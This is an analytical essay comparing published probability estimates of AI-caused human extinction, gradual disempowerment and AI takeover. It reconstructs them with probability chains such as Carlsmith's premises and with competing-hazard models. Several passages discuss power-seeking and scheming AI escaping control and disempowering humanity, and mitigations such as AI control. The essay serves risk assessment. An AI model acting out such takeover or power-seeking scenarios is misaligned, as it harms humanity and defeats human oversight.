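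In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gives humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He puts a 35% chance on people losing control of one of the first few AGI systems and dying out as a result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) He puts the remaining 50% on people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI, then dying out from pollution, a lack of resources, war, or all three.

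Critch calls the gradual process industrial dehumanization. Industries automate until together they can sustain an economy that needs no humans as producers or consumers. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept this willingly and to gain power from it until AI replaces them too.

Critch also estimates when extinction would become inevitable, which is something like Kokotajlo's point of no return, and when the last people would die. For the early loss of control, 28 of the 35 percentage points are for extinction becoming inevitable before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. For industrial dehumanization, 40 of the 50 points are for extinction becoming inevitable between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. If an organiser asked him only for the probability of extinction by 2040, he might say about 30%, nearly all of it from the early loss of control,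 even though he gives industrial dehumanization the higher probability overall.

One reader of *My theory of change* asked whether the two dangers were really separate, since an AI that escaped control might not need decades of industrial change to kill everyone. Critch replied that the 50% covers only futures with no earlier loss of control. If an early AGI escapes and then builds the industries that kill people, he counts this in the 35%. The two figures can therefore be added, and they imply a conditional probability:

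P(gradual extinction | no extinction from early loss of control) = 0.50 / 0.65 = 0.77, or 77%

If researchers removed the early danger completely and nothing else changed, humanity's chance of survival would rise only from 15% to 23%.

The 50% covers only extinction, so it still isn't quite the probability of an uncontrolled outcome, which would include futures where people survive without any influence. Critch seems to think there are few of these, because he says that humans must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He also doesn't give coups a separate category. A permanent dictatorship that kept people alive would fall within the 15% for survival. If a group used obedient AI to seize power and deliberately cause human extinction, Critch would probably count that in the 50%, even though it would be a human power grab.

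Based partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. But his colleagues are not a random sample of developers, and saying this in conversation is very different from helping to cause extinction. Another reader objected that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, the difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do about it. AI could help with both, and a gradual process would leave years to use that help. This objection is a good reason to doubt a figure as high as 50%, though it assumes that people could still act once they agreed.

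### Figures that cover several outcomes

David Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, but didn't divide it between acute and gradual disempowerment. He told Wiblin he would call it doom if he could see in 2100 that almost everything he values had been destroyed, and that whatever was directing civilisation was unlikely to produce anything valuable. This could include outcomes in which people aren't literally dead but have, for example, been forced to become poor digital copies of themselves that nobody ever runs.

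His main reason for such a high figure is competition. He thinks every animal has had to evolve into something it would find alien or die, and that humans are in the same position by default. He admits that his standard is parochial. He would still call it a kind of doom if he, his family and most other people died and fairly interesting beings replaced them.

Wiblin then asked how much lower the figure would be if Duvenaud thought a dynamic future full of intelligent beings was good, even if he didn't find what they did beautiful. Duvenaud said it would be 5–10%. The remaining danger is that one stable power dominates the world and gets most of its values wrong. His probability therefore falls by 60 to 75 percentage points without any change in what he expects to happen.

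Those 60 to 75 points describe futures in which competition wins and nobody rules permanently, but they aren't Duvenaud's missing estimate for uncontrolled outcomes. They could include many takeovers, because AI systems could seize power from people and then compete with each other. Duvenaud also told 80,000 Hours that some faster loss of power would probably follow the gradual one. His answers don't show how many of these futures include a takeover.

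A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, the forum post about the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, gave a probability of "40%-ish" to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy. The commenter thought this much more likely than a direct takeover by scheming AI, which secretly works against the people in charge of it. They gave 20% for scheming and about 10% for takeover after mitigations such as AI control, which limits the harm that untrustworthy AI can do.

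Most of the 40% could be futures in which a few people are in control. The commenter was answering someone who expected power to end up with some humans or with misaligned AI, and began by agreeing that concentrated power was highly probable. A loss of democracy might also be temporary or affect only some countries, in which case it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. The comment is therefore compatible with almost any probability from zero to about 40% for a catastrophe that leaves no one in control.

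The 10% for takeover is hard to interpret too. It most naturally means the overall probability of a takeover once people have tried to prevent one. It could also mean that a scheming AI would succeed 10% of the time, which would make the overall probability 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors said that much of their interest in gradual disempowerment came from thinking it makes takeover more likely. If so, some of the takeovers in the 10% would happen only because people had already lost influence.

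Another forum post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives stable autocracy a probability of more than 50% as the world's default outcome. It describes how gradual disempowerment, rather than a deliberate power grab, could lead there. Because somebody rules an autocracy, this is a high estimate for gradual disempowerment but not an estimate for outcomes that leave no one in control. It also describes the current trajectory, so the author could consistently give a lower probability after allowing for people changing course. The post's simulation suggests that the time for doing so will run out around 2027.

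### A ratio without a probability

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson considers scenarios in which all humans are disempowered even though researchers have solved alignment. He guesses that these are ten times less likely than "extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". He gives no date and no probability for either side, so converting the ratio into a probability requires an assumption.

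If concentrated power and misalignment together have a 10% probability, Davidson's ratio gives a 1% probability that everyone is disempowered. If each has a 10% probability and they don't overlap, the ratio gives 1% or 2%, depending on whether "or" means that total disempowerment is compared with either one alone or with the two combined. He might also have meant the probability of disempowerment if researchers solve alignment. If that conditional probability were 1% and alignment had a 60% chance of being solved, the overall probability would be 0.6%.

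The ratio sets a ceiling whatever the starting assumption. Call the probability of total disempowerment x. The alternatives then have a probability of at least 10x, and if the outcomes don't overlap, they can't add up to more than 100%:

x + 10x ≤ 100%, so x ≤ 9.1%

Even someone who was certain that one of these disasters would happen could give total disempowerment with solved alignment no more than about 9%.

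The total probability of uncontrolled outcomes could be higher than this. Davidson also described a scenario in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, which belongs with the misalignment catastrophes on the other side of his comparison. If those catastrophes had a 10% probability and nobody seized power in a fifth of them, those cases would add 2 percentage points to the 1% from the ratio. Two-thirds of the resulting 3% would come from a kind of future that the ratio doesn't isolate.

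Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. He says that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. He would therefore be unlikely to count a successful handover as a catastrophe. Someone who considers self-government part of humanity's potential would count it as one, and could give a much higher probability of catastrophe while expecting the same future.

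### Comparing the estimates

The table gives each event as its author described it. Only the value in the last row depends on an added assumption.

| Source | Event | Date | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Extinction after people lose control of an early AGI | Four-fifths of the probability falls before 2030 | None | 35% |
| Critch | Extinction after people gradually cede control | Four-fifths falls between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths by 2050 | None, but it excludes futures with an earlier loss of control | 50% |
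| Duvenaud | Destruction of almost everything he values | 2100 | None | 70–80% |
| Duvenaud | A bad future, if he valued flourishing competition | 2100 | Different values | 5–10% |
| Forum commenter | Gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy | None given | None given | About 40% |
| Forum commenter | Direct takeover by scheming AI | None given | People try to prevent it | About 10% |
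| *Concentration risk* | Stable autocracy | Chance to intervene ends around 2027 | The current trajectory continues | Over 50% |
| Davidson | Disempowerment of all humans although alignment is solved | None given | The alternatives together have an assumed probability of 10% | 1% |

Some of these people may disagree much less than their numbers make it seem. If the commenter's 40% covers only concentrated power and total disempowerment, in Davidson's ratio of ten to one, then concentrated power gets 36.4% and total disempowerment gets 3.6%. The commenter and Davidson could therefore hold the same view of the future, even though one published 40% and the other wrote that total disempowerment was unlikely.

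Critch's total of 85% and Duvenaud's of 70–80% might differ more than the numbers suggest. Duvenaud would count it as doom if people lived on comfortably in a world that had lost nearly everything he values, but Critch would count that as survival. Both totals would include a future in which everyone had died and admirable machines had replaced them, though Duvenaud's would no longer include it if his values changed.

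The gap between Critch and Davidson is different, because no choice of total can close it. Davidson's ratio implies at most about 9% for total disempowerment with solved alignment, while Critch gives 50% to gradual extinction. They could agree only if misaligned AI were involved in at least 41 of Critch's 50 percentage points. But Critch stresses that obedient AI wouldn't solve the problem, because people who don't mind human extinction could give the orders. He says he is dismayed that people pay so little attention to how the economy will be managed once AI is obedient enough to do all human work.

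Davidson and Critch disagree mainly about whether people could stop the process. Davidson expects a small number of leaders with honest AI advisers to cooperate. Critch thinks survival requires the whole world to permanently prioritize industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. He hopes these industries would then have the money and motive to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He gives humanity about a 15% chance of succeeding. A forecaster choosing between the two views should ask how often rivals have kept agreements that required each of them to give up a large advantage, and whether AI would make such agreements easier to keep. Neither researcher presents enough evidence on this to justify the confidence his figure implies.

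### How much the figures can support

The 40% appears near the end of a long forum comment that is mostly about other things. The words "ballpark", "-ish" and "let's say" indicate that the commenter hadn't calculated it. The comment is reasonable evidence that the commenter considers a slow loss of power several times as likely as a direct takeover. But the figure is too rough to distinguish from 30%, and it shouldn't be read as an estimate for gradual disempowerment alone.

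Duvenaud has thought about the subject much longer, but he gave his answer aloud in an interview. He also told Wiblin that he is an amateur in history, economics and sociology, on which much of his argument depends. He said he hoped experts in those fields would be provoked into doing a better job. Unlike a survey, the interview allowed Wiblin to ask a follow-up question, and the reply showed that most of the 70–80% depends on what Duvenaud values.

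Critch wrote his figures down, with dates, so readers could check whether they were consistent, and they mostly are. In a reply to one reader of *My theory of change*, he quotes his own post as putting 44% between 2030 and 2040, where the post now has 40%. Since 44 is 80% of 55, he may have lowered the gradual figure from 55% to 50% without updating every number, or he may have miscalculated. In the same reply he puts the chance that everyone will be dead by 2050 at about 85%. The post gives dates for only 68 of those 85 percentage points, so the other 17 would also have to end in extinction by 2050.

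A forecast can be inaccurate even if its probabilities add up correctly. Critch mentions more than a decade of private forecasting practice, but other people can't check that record. One of his public forecasts, an 80% chance of AGI before the end of 2029, should be checkable fairly soon. Even if AGI arrives by then, that would be better evidence of how well he predicts technology than of whether people would let an automated economy kill them.

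These figures also come from a small and unusual group. People who expect gradual disempowerment to matter are more likely to write about it, and someone who gives it 0.1% has little reason to publish the number. Davidson is a partial exception, but he wrote his notes because he was studying the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Duvenaud is one of that paper's authors, and the commenter was also discussing it, so three of the four views grew out of the same argument. Critch's estimate is the most specific, and also the most independent because he published it in 2024, before the paper appeared.

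## Building an estimate from its parts

Critch, Duvenaud and Davidson published their figures without a calculation that readers could check step by step. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, provided one for a takeover by power-seeking AI. He split the danger into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities.

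### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern the period up to 2070, which Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether they came true. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people.
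2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than about $1 trillion of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
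6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the probability of all six is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

Carlsmith's answer in April 2021 was about 5%, which he called highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. A product of six numbers can easily move that far. If all six premises had a probability of 60%, the total would be 4.7%, and if all six had 70%, it would be 11.8%. (These values are invented, and Carlsmith's differed from premise to premise.)

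Carlsmith cared less about the number than about giving people something specific to disagree with. Someone who thinks the third premise is too pessimistic can change its probability and see how the total changes, which nobody can do with Duvenaud's 70–80%. Other people have used the chain this way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turned the premises into a similar list of claims and marked the ones whose evidence it would examine. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports that the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review his argument and forecast its premises.

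The total covers only catastrophes in which all six premises hold. If a laboratory built a dangerous system out of curiosity despite weak incentives, for example, the second premise would be false, and the total would exclude any resulting catastrophe. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI safety research, therefore described the 5% as a lower bound.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related criticism that the chain may push readers towards low estimates, because it lays out the steps to a catastrophe instead of the steps to a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Suppose a forecaster thinks that reaching safety requires four successes and gives each an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened, which makes the chance of safety only 41%. She might also think that a catastrophe requires four failures, give each a 50% chance, and arrive at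 6%. If humanity must eventually end up either safe or ruined, her first estimate implies a 59% chance of ruin, which contradicts her second, and she would learn something by working out why they differ.

Carlsmith's figure doesn't cover outcomes that leave no one in control, and he didn't mean it to. His subject is AI systems that escape people's control and disempower them. He doesn't assume that people should always keep power. Competition matters in his argument, but as a reason people might deploy dangerous systems.

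### Steps towards an uncontrolled outcome

An estimate for a catastrophe that leaves no one in control could reuse some of Carlsmith's premises. AI would still have to become capable, and people would still need reasons to use it, though it wouldn't have to understand the effects of gaining power. The third and fourth premises would drop out, because no AI has to seek power. The fifth, that humanity loses its influence, would need a different cause. The sixth, that this loss is a catastrophe, would be harder to judge, because people might have given up their influence willingly and be living well. Most of the estimating would concern the steps between AI becoming useful and people losing their influence.

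*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks, each as a hazard that leads to an event and then to a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. In a flowchart based on a gradual disempowerment scenario, companies and institutions use AI widely, people lose the jobs that supported them, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

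Chin points out that most people want this hazard, so it is hard to prevent at the source. Most protection has to come later, through how society adopts AI and provides for people. A forecaster would therefore give the first step a high probability and be more uncertain about the others. But the flowchart goes from lost jobs to poverty and leaves out what the state does. Davidson expects people to live on capital or on taxes from an automated economy, and if he is right, lost jobs would not lead to poverty. Chin assigns no probabilities and presents each pathway as one scenario among many.

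Sienicki and Sienicki give a more general sequence. Authority over important decisions passes to AI, people's influence erodes, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They say that every transition needs its own evidence, and that blocking one reduces the risk only from routes that depend on it. They don't put numbers on the sequence either, but they do give it a place in the total. Let C be an AI-related disaster on the scale of civilisation, and E the permanent loss of humanity's existence, its civilisation or its influence. Then

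P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and 30% of such disasters end in permanent loss. The chance of permanent loss through such a disaster is then 3%. If permanent loss without any such disaster has a 4% chance, the total is 7%. A forecaster who reports 3% as the total has given gradual disempowerment a probability of zero, though she may feel that she has left it open. The 4% would also include a quiet coup, so it isn't a probability for uncontrolled outcomes alone.

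### A chain with invented numbers

The following chain has four steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces most human work | 0.8 | 80% |
| Institutions stop answering to people | 0.6 | 48% |
| Attempts to correct this fail | 0.5 | 24% |
| The loss is permanent | 0.4 | 9.6% |

If the last probability is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the total falls to 2.4%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about automation, politics and the chances of reform, but give totals that differ by a factor of four because they disagree about permanence, the step that observation can do least to settle. A forecaster who isn't sure the loss would be bad also needs a step like Carlsmith's sixth premise.

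She can't always change one step and leave the others alone. Suppose governments become better at correcting their mistakes, and the probability that correction fails drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The total seems to halve, to 4.8%. But governments would probably succeed mostly in the easy cases, so the remaining failures would be the stubborn ones. If 70% of those were permanent, the total would be

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.084, or 8.4%

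Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn that preventing milder disasters can make the average remaining disaster harder to recover from, even though it makes the world safer.

Splitting a chain into more steps tends to lower the total, because all the steps have to happen, whereas splitting a leftover category tends to raise its estimate. Someone might split the second step into the economy, the state and culture, and give each a 60% chance of no longer depending on people. Those three multiply to 21.6%, which lowers the total from 9.6% to 3.5%. This would be too low if dependence on people declines in all three together, as Kulveit and his colleagues expect, because the second and third probabilities should then be close to 100% given the first.

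Like Carlsmith's 5%, the 9.6% leaves out other routes. People might lose their influence through culture and politics even if AI never replaces most human work. That scenario has a 20% probability in this estimate, and if it had a 5% chance of ending in permanent loss of influence, it would add 1 percentage point, for a total of 10.6%. Adding such branches is better than raising the probabilities in the main chain to make up for what it omits.

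### Starting from survival

Another method is to list the ways humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four in *AI Survival Stories*. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

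The table shows some of their examples. The first four figures in each row are chances of success.

| Forecaster | Scientific barriers | Ban | AI's goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts AI's goals most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
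| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper gives this as the ratio between their chances of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.) Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a very low p(doom) must be very confident in particular protections. Someone who gives the first two protections a combined 80% chance of working must give the other two a combined chance of at least 75% to keep p(doom) at or below 5%.

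The arithmetic is sound, but these four protections suit a takeover much better than an uncontrolled outcome. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not a world in which AI systems hold political control and leave people free in their private lives. They mention gradual economic disempowerment as one way AI might destroy humanity, but don't estimate how likely it is compared with a virus or a war. They also describe a future in which several misaligned AI systems fail to destroy humanity because they are locked in a stable conflict with each other, and treat it as a special kind of survival. If people in that future had private freedom but no say in where civilisation was going, it would be close to a fragmented loss of control.

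The third protection raises a similar problem. AI whose goals keep it from harming people counts as a success, yet Duvenaud thinks people could lose control of the future even with AI that faithfully serves its operators. A list for uncontrolled outcomes would need other protections. AI might never replace most human work (20%), institutions might go on answering to people anyway (40%), people might correct the failure (50%), or they might recover later (60%). These are the opposites of the four steps in the invented chain, so the probability that all of them fail is still 9.6%. Someone who started with the list of protections might give different numbers, because naming a possibility tends to make it seem more likely. Trying both versions is an easy way to check how firm an estimate is.

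### Four parameters without expert estimates

Growiec and Prettner built their economic model around four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the probability that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within a given period. If it arrives, p₂ is the probability that it takes over the most important decisions. If it takes over, p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing. If its goals are good at first, p₄ is the probability that it can't correct them when circumstances change or it discovers a mistake. Then

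p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four parameters are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. It is about 20% if the AI is certain to arrive, p₂ and p₃ are 30%, and p₄ is 50%. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the parameters, so they chose values that roughly reproduced the totals of well-known people, and warned readers not to attribute the values to those people. Because such different values can give almost the same total, readers cannot infer the beliefs behind a published p(doom) from the total alone.

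In this model, AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over. Because Growiec and Prettner count voluntary delegation as a takeover, p₂ can include a slow handover driven by competition. Someone who reused the formula but counted only seizures of power would set the probability of an uncontrolled outcome to zero. She could avoid this by dividing p₂ into the probability that AI seizes the important decisions and the probability that people hand them over, and estimating the later steps separately for each. A handover that took 30 years might give people more chances to notice that the AI had the wrong goals.

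### When another catastrophe comes first

If a forecaster sorts futures by who is in control at the end, an uncontrolled outcome counts only if nobody has already seized power. Statisticians call this competing risks. In a study of deaths from heart disease, for example, a patient who dies of cancer at 60 can't die of heart disease at 75, even if his arteries were badly diseased.

The usual tool is a hazard, the rate at which an event happens among the cases where it hasn't happened yet. Growiec and Prettner use one for human extinction after an AI takeover. If the hazard is a constant h per year, the probability that the event doesn't happen within T years is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718.

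With three competing risks, let a, g and u be the yearly hazards of an AI takeover, a human power grab and an uncontrolled outcome. If they are constant and the first to happen rules out the others, then

P(uncontrolled within T years) = u / (a + g + u) × (1 − e^(−(a + g + u)T))

The first part is the share of catastrophes that are uncontrolled, and the second is the probability that any of the three happens in time. With invented hazards of 2% for takeovers, 1% for power grabs and 1% for uncontrolled outcomes, the result for 30 years is

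0.01 / 0.04 × (1 − e^(−1.2)) = 0.175, or 17.5%

If an uncontrolled outcome were the only risk, its probability would be 1 − e^(−0.3), or 25.9%. Its probability is lower than that because in some futures somebody seizes power before people would otherwise have lost their influence.

A constant hazard is a poor description of a slow process, because people are unlikely to lose all their influence next year. Suppose instead that the hazard of an uncontrolled outcome is zero for 15 years and 1% a year after that. First the world has to get through 15 years without a takeover or a power grab, which has a probability of e^(−0.03 × 15), or 63.8%. The formula above then applies to the other 15 years:

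0.638 × 0.01 / 0.04 × (1 − e^(−0.04 × 15)) = 0.072, or 7.2%

| When the uncontrolled hazard begins | Probability within 30 years if it is the only risk | Probability within 30 years with the other two risks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 25.9% | 17.5% |
| After 15 years | 13.9% | 7.2% |

A forecaster could therefore believe that disempowerment is quite likely if nothing interrupts it, but still give it a low probability because she expects an interruption. Readers could infer little from her low figure about the strength of the argument for gradual disempowerment. The invented chain should also allow for interruptions. If its 9.6% assumes that nobody seizes power first, and there is a 60% chance that nobody does, the final figure is 5.8%.

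Reducing one danger can also make another look worse. In the delayed example, eliminating the hazard of AI takeover would lower the probability of any catastrophe from 65% to 36%, but it would raise the probability of an uncontrolled outcome from 7.2% to 11.2%. Uncontrolled outcomes would then make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

The formulas use fixed hazards, but Duvenaud expects the erosion of human influence to make coups easier. If the erosion doubles the hazard of a power grab from year 15 onward, the probability of an uncontrolled outcome falls slightly, to 6.7%, while the probability of a power grab rises from 19.3% to 25.5%. Nearly half of the catastrophes due to the erosion would therefore be counted as power grabs.

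### Base rates, linked steps and the end point

Forecasters like to start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Historians can count past coups and see how many succeeded, although the past may be a poor guide to coups with robot armies. There is no similar record of societies in which machines replaced most human work, let alone of ones whose people then lost their influence for good. Growiec and Prettner say their parameters have no historical precedents or even close analogies.

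Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Automated trading had spread for years before American share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. The crash is reasonable evidence that gradual adoption can lead to a sudden, unintended failure. But a forecaster can learn almost nothing from it about the last two steps of the chain, because the market corrected itself before most people knew anything was wrong.

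Researchers could measure some of the component probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people notice dangerous AI behaviour in time, how often they then manage to intervene, and how often they restore essential functions after a disruption. This would make the correction step less of a guess. But how often hospitals recover from software failures doesn't show how often a civilisation would recover, because a hospital that goes back to paper records has working hospitals around it and staff who remember the old system.

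Like the safeguards discussed earlier, the steps may share a cause. Multiplying them doesn't require them to be independent, provided that each probability takes the earlier steps into account, but people who estimate each step separately often forget to do this. Suppose competition between countries will turn out to be either fierce or mild, with equal probability. If it is fierce, each of the last three steps has a 90% chance, and if it is mild, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying them gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average over the two cases:

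(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 0.365, or 36.5%

The chain gives the same result if the forecaster updates as she goes. If the first of the three steps happens, competition is probably fierce, so the second has an 82% chance. If the second also happens, the third has an 89% chance. Failing to update makes her estimate almost three times too low.

The chain also needs an agreed end point. Carlsmith acknowledged that his own premises were imprecise, and this end point is even vaguer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even military AI alone needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It notes that Kulveit and colleagues made it a research priority to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened, and warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they have given up their authority.

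Without a definition, a forecaster can't be sure what her steps mean. She might give "institutions stop answering to people" 60% if it means that governments ignore what most citizens want on most questions, but 10% if it means that citizens can't get any government to do anything. Using 10% and leaving the other steps unchanged would lower the total from 9.6% to 1.6%. But a failure that complete would also be harder to correct and more likely to last. If she raised those two steps to 90% and 80%, the total would be 5.8%. When she redefines one step, she therefore has to estimate every later step again.
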